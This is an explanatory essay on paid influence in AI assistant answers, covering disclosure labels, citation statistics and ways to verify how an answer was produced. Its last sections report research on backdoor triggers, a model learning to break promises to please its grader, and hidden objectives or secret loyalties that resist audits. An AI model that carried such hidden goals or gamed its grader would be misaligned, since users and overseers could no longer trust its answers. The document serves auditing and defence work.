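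Even an accurate label doesn't show how much difference the payment made. In the earlier example, a paid line raised Brand A's share of answers from 22% to 31%. The provider would have to label all 310 mentions in 1,000 answers, since it can't tell which ones the payment caused. About 220 of them, or 71%, would have appeared anyway. A user who rejected every labelled recommendation would therefore mostly reject ones the assistant would have made without a sponsor.

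A provider could label the whole answer instead, for example by stating that Brand A pays to appear in recommendations for vacuums. This would at least warn users about framing and omissions. Wen and colleagues also want disclosure at the level of the answer, because promotion can be part of the retrieved evidence and the model's reasoning, without a separate ad. They want the disclosure to be precise and combined with outside audits of influence on the answers. Precision is important because users learn nothing from a warning that appears on almost every answer.

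### Sources that earn a commission

A provider can only disclose payments it knows about. Many of the pages an assistant reads come from publishers that earn affiliate commissions, and the provider may receive none of that money.

A widely repeated figure is that 86% of AI answers to product questions cite at least one page with a commercial interest. Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, uses it to argue that nearly every shopping answer would need a label. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, traces the figure to GetCited, a Berlin agency that places comparison articles about its clients on media sites so that AI assistants will recommend those clients. GetCited worked with DataPulse Research, which had published the same data under its own name in May. The method is fairly detailed, but GetCited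 has an interest in the result because it benefits if companies believe that such articles shape AI answers.

The researchers wrote 3,334 English questions such as "which payroll software should I choose?" and put them to ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews and Perplexity in April 2026. They loaded the cited pages in an automated browser and searched them for 22 signs of commercial content. Of 106,758 citations, 25.4% led to a page that disclosed a commercial interest. Most of these pages carried affiliate disclosures (21.4% of all citations), while no more than 1.8% of citations led to a page with an explicit advertising label.

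| Assistant | Average sources per answer | Commercial share of citations | Answers citing at least one such page | Answers relying mostly on such pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 10 | 31.1% | 89% | 17% |
| Google AI Overviews | 9 | 23.6% | 77% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 19 | 22.5% | 91% | 5% |

The 86% is high partly because assistants cite many pages. If each of ChatGPT's 19 sources had an independent 22.5% chance of being commercial, 99% of its answers would cite at least one. The real figure of 91% is lower because commercial pages tend to cluster in the same answers. The 86% also excludes the one in six ChatGPT answers for which the researchers couldn't match any source. If they had counted those answers as free of commercial sources, the overall figure would have been about 81%.

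Other companies have published very different numbers. The marketing company LQ Digital attributes 16.1% of AI citations to affiliate publishers. Generative Pulse's *Earned Media Consistently Drives AI Citations, Holding at 84%* (2026), a release from the public relations software company Muck Rack, puts paid and advertorial content at 0.3%. Much of this gap probably comes from definitions. GetCited counts a review in a magazine that earns commissions as commercial content, but Muck Rack could count it as journalism. Each company's number also suits its business. GetCited sells placement in comparison articles, and Muck Rack sells software to people who seek press coverage.

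None of these studies shows that commissions changed an answer. A publisher that earns the same fee on every vacuum it reviews has little reason to favor one. It has more reason to leave out a manufacturer that pays no commission, but counting disclosures wouldn't reveal the omission.

Pachal also objects that users might take a label about the source to mean that somebody had paid the assistant's provider. They could, for example, suspect OpenAI of taking money that went to a magazine. Better wording, such as "this answer relies on sites that earn commissions", would help. A provider could also reserve the notice for answers that rely mostly on such pages. By GetCited's figures, that would be about 11% of answers, few enough for the notice to be informative.

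This seems technically feasible, since GetCited's scan found affiliate disclosures with a precision above 95%. But a provider can't copy a disclosure that the publisher never made. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* examined the "best of" lists that AI assistants and Google cited in response to questions about software. Between 34% and 47% of the lists were self-promotional, and 87% of those put the vendor's own product first. Only 16% clearly disclosed the vendor.

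### What people do with a disclosed conflict

Even if a provider gets the label right, many users will not notice it, as the experiments with sponsored news and chatbot ads showed. Few will follow a source link to find a disclosure there. Pachal cites research by the polling organisation Pew in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects more generally to laws that leave people to protect themselves. The Digital Fairness Act would largely require companies to offer an off switch for addictive features such as endless scrolling. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, which annoyed people until their frustration became an argument against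 privacy law. A label on every shopping answer could provoke a similar backlash. A ban on paid influence in answers would avoid this because users wouldn't have to read anything, though someone would still have to detect violations.

Users who do read a label have to decide how far to discount the advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore studied this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another participant who had examined the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

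Advisers with an incentive for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who profited from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about the incentive and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice more, guessing about $6 below it compared with $3 below the undisclosed advice. But the disclosed advice was $4 higher, so their guesses were still about a dollar higher than those of people who did not know about the conflict, and disclosure helped the advisers at the guessers' expense.

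Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected people to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate, or they may have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. A language model won't necessarily react in either way, but the people who write its system prompt could. With a "Sponsored" label in place, a manager might feel free to approve a more aggressive sales pitch.

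Advisers in the experiment had no reputations to protect and faced no penalties, which makes it a harsh test of disclosure. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure combined with sanctions did reduce biased advice. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private. A dog owner alone with a chatbot has little reason to worry about offending it, so this pressure should be small for AI assistants.

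The coin experiment also had a correct answer, unlike most shopping questions. A guesser who knows the adviser's incentive can at least try to subtract a few dollars from the adviser's estimate. A shopper who sees the word "Sponsored" can't tell whether the payment moved a vacuum to first place from second or from fortieth. In the bookshop experiment, a warning and labels made people only slightly less likely to choose sponsored books, and even that effect was uncertain.

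### Deterrence and a simpler case for regulators

Labels can do good even if few users read them, because a duty to disclose also affects which deals a company makes. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and the advice improved. An AI provider also has this choice, unlike Cain's advisers, and might refuse a deal that it would be embarrassed to describe beneath its answers.

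A disclosure rule makes enforcement much simpler. To prove a violation, a regulator needs only evidence of a payment for ranking and an answer without the label. It doesn't have to show how many recommendations the money changed.

Larger fines would strengthen the deterrent. In the earlier example, a $50 million fine deterred a $10 million deal only if the chance of getting caught was at least 20%. For a provider with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 6% would be $1.2 billion, which would deter the same deal even if the chance of getting caught was just under 1%. But a company may pay much less than the maximum, and LendEDU paid only $350,000.

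Honest labels also help outsiders. Researchers could study who saw ChatGPT's ads because OpenAI had labeled the ads and kept them separate from the answers. If the sponsors had instead paid for phrases inside the answers, the researchers would have had nothing comparable to count.

### When there is no label

People may trust an answer too much because it has no label. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe the ones without warnings. Sponsored labels on the cards below ChatGPT's answers could similarly make people more confident that the text above the cards is unpaid.

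According to one economic theory, buyers can learn something from a company's silence, because honest companies will prove they have nothing to hide if they can, and buyers can assume the worst of the rest. AI providers can't yet prove this, so an honest provider and one that hides its sponsors can show the same unlabelled answer.

A missing label is more reassuring when providers label a larger share of their paid answers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a recommendation is paid for. If providers label 80% of paid recommendations, a missing label lowers that chance to about 1%. If they label 20%, it lowers the chance only to about 4%. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of paid AI answers is labeled.

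For the software lists that Minuttia and Convex Works studied, a missing disclosure is little evidence that a list isn't self-promotional. If 40% of the cited lists are self-promotional and 16% of those clearly disclose the vendor, then an estimated 36% of the lists with no disclosure are self-promotional too.

Some influence would go unlabelled even if every provider obeyed the law. Paid-ranking rules don't apply when a provider favours its own products, or when a seller steers the answer through web pages without paying the provider. In both cases the dog owner would see a recommendation with no label, and the provider could truthfully say it had taken no money.

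## Verifiable records of how an answer was produced

A provider that has taken no money for a recommendation has no good way to prove it. It would have to convince the user, roughly, that model M produced the answer under instructions P, with documents R, and that no advertiser data reached the model. Salvi and colleagues observe that auditing is hard for anyone who can't see a system's objectives, constraints and logs, so outsiders would learn a lot even from proof of part of this claim.

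The part about advertiser data is the hardest, because showing that something was absent takes a complete record. Such a record is possible in principle, because a model computes each answer from its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusted), the text it is given and a series of random choices. If a provider could prove that a record contained all of that text, anyone could search it for advertiser data. But a payment could still determine which documents R contains, without any advertiser data reaching the model.

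Five methods cover different parts of the claim:

| Method | What it can show | Who can check | Whom they must still trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | The text of P | Anyone | The provider, to use that text | In use at Anthropic and xAI |
| Signed record | That the provider sent this answer to this request | Anyone with the record | The provider, about everything the user can't see | Proposals |
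| Transparency log | That nobody has changed or removed an entry | Anyone who can read the log | Whoever wrote the entry | In use for web certificates and Apple's server software |
| Remote attestation | Which software a server runs, and possibly M and P | The user's device | The chipmaker, and whoever inspected the software | In use at Apple, for privacy |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That M computed the answer from a given input | Anyone with an ordinary computer | The authors of the checking program | Prototypes |

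### Published system prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, with a date for each version. Anyone can search them for a brand name or compare one version with the next. The published material doesn't include the prompts that business customers write for products built on Claude, and in 2025 the published prompt for Claude 4 also left out the instructions for tools such as web search.

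xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, started publishing after a public failure. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and had got around its review process. It then put Grok's prompts on GitHub, tightened the rules for changing them and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock. There was no sign of a sponsor, so this was a deliberate slant that nobody had paid for.

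Two months later Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed outdated instructions that a change to other code had added. A model can thus receive instructions from several places, and a published file may contain only some of them.

Outsiders also can't check that the published prompt is the one in use. A user can ask the assistant to repeat its prompt and check the reply against the published one, but the provider can instruct the model to leave out a line. Publishing the prompt still makes deception riskier, because any employee who sees the real one could expose the difference.

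### Signed records

A signed record starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually 32 bytes long. Changing one comma in the file changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The provider signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

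*AEX* (2026) proposes adding such signatures to providers' APIs. The server puts the request into a standard format, hashes the request and the answer, and signs a statement that the two belong together. If the server sends the answer in pieces, it chains the hashes so that nobody can drop or reorder a piece.

A signed record of how an answer was produced would help in disputes over screenshots. The users who posted ChatGPT's app suggestions, for example, had no proof that their screenshots were real, and such a record would have provided it.

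An answer that the assistant really gave can still mislead when shown alone. *VCT* (2026), which designs verifiable transcripts of AI conversations, points out that users can regenerate answers, edit earlier questions and delete messages, so a conversation may have no single true history. Suppose an unsponsored assistant names Brand A in 22% of its answers. Someone who regenerates the answer 20 times has a 99% chance of seeing Brand A at least once and could present that one signed answer as typical, so a fair record would have to include the other 19.

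A signature also covers only what the provider chooses to sign. AEX's records do not prove that there was no hidden prompt or retrieval. The provider could add fingerprints of P and R to the record, but the user would have to trust that they were the right ones. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". That is a little harsh, since a provider that signs a false record creates evidence against itself, which a regulator or former employee could later use.

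### Transparency logs

A dishonest provider could sign one record for the user and another for an auditor. It could also quietly replace last month's system prompt with a cleaner version. A transparency log prevents this by making every entry part of a public record that nobody can change unnoticed. Most such logs use a hash tree. With eight records, it works like this:

1. The log's operator hashes each record, which gives h1 to h8.
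2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The hash of h1 and h2 together is h12, and the other pairs give h34, h56 and h78.
3. It repeats this with the four new hashes, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes those two together. The result is the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

Suppose a user holds record 3 and wants to know whether it is in the log. The user hashes the record to get h3 and asks the operator for three other hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The user then hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34, h12 and h34 to get h1234, and h1234 and h5678 to get the root. If this root matches the published one, the record is in the log exactly as the user holds it, because any change to it would have produced a different root.

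Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to this check. A log of eight (2³) entries takes three hashes. A million is just under 2²⁰, so a user can check one entry among a million with 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A billion entries would take 30 hashes.

A similar calculation shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. An operator could still show one tree to users and a different one to auditors, so logs need independent witnesses who compare the roots that different people have received.

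Web browsers already depend on such logs. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has required certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, to enter new certificates in public logs. A website's owner can then discover a certificate that someone else obtained in the site's name.

System prompts would suit a public log well because they are few and short. If a provider had to log every version before using it, even a paid line that was live for one afternoon would stay on the record. Conversations are harder to log because, as *VCT* points out, transparency logs rely on public auditing and conversations with an assistant are private.

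One option is to log only a fingerprint (a hash) of each conversation and let the user keep the text. The provider should mix a random number into each fingerprint. Otherwise, someone reading the log could hash "best treatment for hair loss" and a thousand similar questions and look for matches.

None of this checks whether an entry was true when the provider wrote it.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gives the user a reason to believe the entry, because a chip in the server reports what the server is running. The chip contains a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. When the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and the chip updates a running total called the measurement:

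new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next piece)

The software can add to this total but can't reset it, so the final value depends on everything the server loaded and in what order. The user's device then sends the server a new random number, which the chip signs together with the measurement. Because the number is new, the server can't replay an old signature. Finally, the device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

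How much this proves about an answer depends on what the server measures. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype whose attestation covers the software packages, the commands that start them and the storage they can open. The packages contain fingerprints of the model's files, and the server loads only weights that match them. A provider could include the system prompt in the same way. An attested list of storage and network connections could also show that the answering software had no route to the ad database, which comes close to showing that no advertiser data reached the model.

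*Trust, but verify* (2025) objects that even if someone can verify that a certain model is running inside protected hardware, they can't verify that the server uses it to answer requests. A provider could run the verified model on one machine and answer requests from another.

Apple's solution to this problem is Private Cloud Compute, the servers that have handled the harder Apple Intelligence requests since 2024. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements appear in a public transparency log can read and answer it. Apple also publishes the servers' software so that researchers can inspect it.

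Apple built the system to keep requests private, and its attestations don't show that an answer is unslanted. They do limit where Apple could conceal the source of a slant. If Apple added a sponsor's instruction to the server software, the instruction would be in a file that outside researchers can examine. Someone has to examine the file, because a matching measurement shows only that the server runs the published program, not that the program is free of such instructions.

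*KNOX* (2026) extends attestation to AI agents, which may take dozens of steps before they book or buy anything. It derives a policy for the run from the user's prompt, the applicable regulations and a list of permitted operations, then signs a statement about every model call and decision. The signature ties the policy to those inputs, so nobody can later swap in a more permissive policy. A shopping agent with such a record would have trouble hiding an extra call to a sponsor's shop, but the record would not show whether the shop's reply was slanted.

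### Proofs of a model's computation

Attestation relies on a chip's secrets staying secret. Cryptographers are working on proofs that rely on mathematics instead. These proofs use the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that the product of A and B is C, and that each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the work would take a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

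A(Br) = Cr

This takes about three million multiplications. If the provider commits to C before learning r and the checker draws r from a large enough range, a wrong C will almost never pass.

Modern systems extend related ideas to a whole model and use cryptography to hide the tables from the checker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof then shows the checker that those weights produced the answer, without revealing anything else about them.

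Until recently such proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on other ways to verify a model's work, cites a system by Chen and colleagues that took 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. It also cites an estimate that zkLLM (2024) would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate multiplies the 803 seconds zkLLM needed to prove one pass through a larger model by 2,000. But according to *Sable* (2026), zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight and token, which implies that one pass already covered about 2,000 tokens. A prover that waits for the finished answer and handles it in one pass would therefore need only minutes.

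In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for the same 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds on one data-centre chip.

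*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Making the proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

Proving the answer to every shopping question would cost too much, but a provider could prove a sample. If an outsider picked one answer in a thousand at random, after the provider had sent and logged it, the proofs would add 7% to 9% to the cost of running the model.

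Other researchers cut the cost by accepting a weaker guarantee or a narrower one:

| System | Model | Reported cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | Slow |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which 17 billion are active per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 72 to 94 times the normal chip time |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds per response | Checks a random sample of the steps |
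| Commitment with spot checks | 7 billion | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | Weaker guarantee, and reveals some weights |

The first and last rows come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In its method, the provider puts every intermediate number of the computation into a hash tree and reveals only the few that a checker asks for. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) also uses commitments arranged in trees, and reports that they add less than 1% to the provider's running time for LLaMA 2.

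### What a valid proof could still hide

Most of this research aims to detect providers that secretly run a cheaper model to save money. A proof designed for that purpose can miss a paid slant in the answers.

Song's FlashProve-Next comes closest to the user's claim. Its proof covers the weights, the hidden prompts, any content the provider injects and the rule for choosing tokens. But it has a tolerance that, at the default setting, would let a provider replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass.

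This tolerance hardly matters for catching a provider that runs a cheaper model throughout, but a sponsor may need only a few tokens changed. In a 200-token answer, the provider could replace up to 99, and a hotel's name takes perhaps three. Once the sponsor's hotel is in the sentence, the model will explain why it is a good choice, and the provider can generate all those later tokens by the rules. According to Song, a stricter tolerance of 10% makes the proof take 6.6 times as much work. Even then, the provider could replace 19 of the 200 tokens.

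FlashProve covers every layer of the model instead of a sample. Song objects that FlashProve and its predecessors prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies serve a version with faster, less exact arithmetic. The two versions can produce different outputs when two tokens are almost equally likely, so an honest provider could be unable to prove the answer it gave.

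A provider can commit to its prompt without publishing it. The proof then shows that the committed prompt was the one in use, but it is still valid if that prompt contains a paid line about Brand A. The commitment is useful only if someone the user trusts, such as an auditor, can read the prompt.

Services that choose among several models for each request also need to prove that they chose honestly. *VeriRouter* (2026) lets them do this without revealing their private data. It adds about four seconds to each reply, or 0.11 seconds if the service chooses a model only once per session.

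*LatentAudit* (2026) uses a model's internal numbers to check whether an answer is faithful to the pages that the search returned. In a test with medical questions, it scored a faithful answer above an unfaithful one about 98% of the time. Each check costs $0.0006, or $0.0017 with a zero-knowledge proof recorded on a blockchain. The check might catch a battery claim that no retrieved page supports, but it would not help if a seller had written the page, since an answer that repeats the seller's claims would count as faithful.

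### A disputed hotel recommendation

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon under €150 a night, and it recommends Hotel A. The user sleeps badly, learns that Hotel B around the corner is quieter and €30 cheaper, and accuses the assistant's provider of selling the recommendation.

No major assistant is known to give users a record that could settle this. Imagine one that does. It runs on attested servers, which save the details of each answer and put a fingerprint of them in a public log before the user sees the answer. The user lets an auditor open the record:

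| Part of the record | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Model | The version that the provider announced in November |
| System prompt | The published text, which names no hotel or booking site |
| Documents | Eight web pages, six of which praise Hotel A and one of which lists Hotel B |
| Ad system's input | The topic of the conversation and the user's general location |
| Ad system's output | One card for Hotel C, which the server sent to the screen and not to the model |

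If the record is complete, it rules out a paid line in the system prompt and any ad text in the model's input. It also shows that information flows from the conversation to the ad system but not back, as OpenAI promises for ChatGPT. OpenAI also has a practical reason to keep the two systems apart. EconoTimes reports that the separation prevents a delay or failure in the ad service from holding up a reply. An attested record would let outsiders confirm the separation.

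Several causes remain possible. Someone may have paid the search service to rank Hotel A's pages higher. To check this, the auditor would also need the ranking software and its inputs, because the record omits the thousands of pages that the service didn't return. Hotel A may have hired a firm to place favourable pages where assistants would find them. Some of the eight pages in the record may belong to publishers that earn commissions on bookings. Training may also have given the model a preference for Hotel A, whether or not anyone paid for it.

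The record can also provide direct evidence of an honest error. Suppose one of the eight pages is a 2019 review that calls Hotel A "wonderfully silent", but a bar opened next door in 2024. The model has repeated an outdated fact, and the auditor can point to the sentence it came from.

These findings should lower the user's suspicion without ending it. Suppose the user put the chance of payment at 14% beforehand, and six in ten paid schemes would have left a trace in the prompt or the ad system's records. A clean record lowers the chance to

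(0.14 × 0.4) ÷ (0.14 × 0.4 + 0.86) ≈ 6%

A provider that knows what the log covers could take payment in a way the log doesn't record. If only two in ten schemes would leave a trace, finding no trace in the log lowers the chance of paid influence only to about 12%.

The auditor can also use the record to run an experiment. Qiu and Mei list three practical requirements for trustworthy commercial influence. Outsiders must be able to identify an intervention, estimate how much difference it made, and contest it, for example by opting out. The record helps with the first and makes the second possible, because it preserves the exact text that the model received, a baseline that outside testers rarely have. The auditor can have the attested server answer the same question 1,000 times with all eight pages and 1,000 times without the two from Hotel A's marketing agency. If Hotel A's share falls from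 70% to 40%, those two pages account for 30 percentage points.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) warns that it is difficult to check a computation by running it again when it depends on data that keep changing, such as prices. By the time the user complains, Hotel A may cost €180 and a live search may return different pages, so saved copies of the original pages matter.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A record detailed enough to settle the hotel dispute contains the user's travel plans, and records of other questions could reveal an illness or a debt. Logging only fingerprints keeps this text out of public view, but the provider or the user still has to store the text itself. Users who delete their copy lose the means to dispute the answer. Providers that store everything for possible disputes create a new target for hackers.

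A middle course is to let protected software examine the record and release only a report. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a prototype of this kind. In a test, the user and the provider retrieved the same report, with the same reasons for the disclosure, and it did not repeat a secret from the conversation. But the model itself selected what to redact, so another report might reveal a secret.

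Providers may also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Competitors could copy a good system prompt, and sellers who learned exactly how a search service ranks pages could exploit its method. Anthropic and xAI have published prompts and stayed in business, which suggests that the objection is weak for prompts. It is stronger for ranking software, but an auditor could inspect that software in confidence, and attestation could then show the public that the inspected version is the one in use.

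### Broken chips and missing entries

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protections in current Intel and AMD server chips. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and memory and recovered secret keys, including keys for signing attestations. Anyone with one of these signing keys can make a server appear to run software that it isn't running.

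The attack requires physical access to the server, and chipmakers do not promise to protect against that. This limit matters more here than it would against a remote hacker, because the suspect is the provider, which owns the machines or rents them from a business partner. If an independent company hosted the servers, the two companies would have to conspire to carry out the attack. Zero-knowledge proofs required at random would also catch some forged attestations, because the proofs don't depend on the chip.

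Incomplete logs are a bigger worry than faked attestations. Faking an attestation is a crime that a whistleblower could expose, while leaving a step out of the log may look like ordinary engineering. Attested software can be set up to withhold an answer until it has logged everything the model received, but this works only inside the attested servers. In the hotel example, the search index, the booking site's prices and the contracts are all outside them. Song also excludes the truth of outside tools' replies from what FlashProve-Next can verify. Each of those services could attest its own part, but any company in the chain that withholds information would leave the record incomplete.

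### Users who will never check

Records can expose paid influence even if very few users would check them after a bad hotel recommendation. Suppose a provider inserts a sponsor into 10,000 answers in a way that the records would reveal, and each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked. The chance that none is checked is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that the provider can't predict who will check and give only those users unsponsored answers.

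Automatic checking avoids this problem. Browsers automatically check web certificates against the rules for public logs, and an iPhone won't send a request to an Apple server it can't verify. An assistant's app could likewise reject an answer whose record was missing or didn't match the log. But the provider usually writes the app too, just as Apple writes the iPhone software that checks its servers. A checker written by someone else, such as a browser maker or a consumer group, would protect users better.

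## Evidence about what an assistant was trained to favour

A model can favour a brand that neither the prompt nor the documents mention, so even a complete record of both may not fully explain an answer. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to recommend a brand in each of 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers, with web search available. The model never searched. Its preferences were in its weights, so an auditor with the full record of those answers would have found little besides the question.

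Training can also tie a preference to a cue. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a toy example in which a small model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. In some training examples, however, the words "Quartz ledger" come before the question and the target answer agrees with the user. The trained model is as accurate as before on ordinary questions but accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. A tester would have to guess the phrase to trigger this behaviour. In a shopping assistant, the cue could be as ordinary as a rival's name, and someone reading the record would see it without being able to tell that it had affected the answer.

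### Stated, rewarded and revealed objectives

People use the word "objective" for three things that can differ. The stated objective is what the provider says the model should do. The rewarded objective is whatever earns high marks from the person or program that grades answers during training. The revealed objective is the one that best explains what the model does.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) wanted a game-playing program to collect a coin, and they rewarded it for doing so. The program instead learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. Its revealed objective differed from its stated and rewarded objectives, even though those two matched, and this became clear only when the researchers moved the coin.

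A provider might state that its assistant recommends the most suitable vacuum, while its graders give higher marks to answers that confidently name one winner. The model could then learn to favour brands that are easy to praise. A provider paid by a sponsor could keep the same stated objective and change the grading to favour the sponsor's products.

OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research have measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run for capability, with no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders valued honesty. The other set swapped these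 preferences. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests on other subjects, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though the trend varied from test to test. The developers were training for ability, but the model apparently also learned to please the grader. OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the promise test compared only two points in one run. Still, the result shows that a model can acquire a goal nobody chose.

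### Brand preferences without brand data

Parikh found something similar for products. When the 102 models in the study were asked to name a running shoe brand, the most common answer was Nike. When they were asked to recommend one and then pick, it was Brooks. The most common answer changed in 26 of the 42 categories, including from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from Chrome to Firefox. Models from every major developer made such switches, so it is unlikely that one sponsor paid for them all.

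Some developers publish their models at each stage of training, so Parikh could look for when the picks changed. In all three of these model families, the largest change came in preference training, when a model learns which of two answers is better. During that stage, the chance of picking the new favourite over the market leader rose by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet the training data contained almost no brand comparisons. In 260,000 pairs of answers used to train OLMo 3, an open model, the better answer to a relevant question named the new favourite only three times.

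Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the other models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the data for one family, Tulu 3, and preference training moved Tulu's picks towards GPT-4o's by 8 points (with a margin of 2 to 14). This result is suggestive but not conclusive, partly because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. If the explanation is right, an auditor would have to examine the judge as well as the training data, because searching the data for brand names would miss the source of the preference.

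The study also found apparent self-preferencing. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Anthropic may have intended this, or it may be a by-product of teaching a model its own name. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did, which is evidence against a general policy of favouring the developer's products.

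### Searching a model for a planted goal

Researchers test whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective by planting one and not telling the auditors what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes the best-known test of this kind, which Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it had learned automated graders score highly, and to keep this secret. Four teams then investigated the model.

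Three of the four teams found the objective, and all three had the model's weights and training data. They searched the data, prompted the model to behave in revealing ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as an outside customer could, and did not find the objective. Four teams are a small sample, and the training data included documents about the graders' supposed tastes, a clue that someone careful who was paying for influence wouldn't leave.

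Later that year, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent working alone solved it 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability and a search of the training data were again the most useful tools. In one run, an agent found signs in the model's internals that the model favoured bottled water, then confirmed in conversation that it recommended bottled water too often. The researchers had developed the agents on the same puzzle, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on a new one.

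Results from one puzzle are weak evidence about others, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool.

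Behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery and self-promotion, were easy to find, but conditional ones were harder. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and ordinary conversation rarely exposed this. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who mentioned working there. With that clue, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Favouring a sponsor only when the user seemed rich would be similarly hard to detect.

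Audit success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions were the easiest to audit. The average success rate was 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Outsiders don't know which of these a paid preference in a commercial model would resemble.

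*AuditBench* also found that tools for looking inside the model did worse than the best tools for questioning it. *AuditBench*'s investigator had no way to search the training data, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2025 game. The best questioning tools needed more control over the model's input than a consumer app gives its users.

A hidden loyalty is harder for outsiders to find when they don't know whom it serves. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to serve one politician's interests in narrow circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who questioned the models in five different ways found nothing until they knew the politician's name, and even then the best method worked in only 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. A language model could pick out the planted examples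 when it read samples of the data, though less precisely when they were a small share of it.

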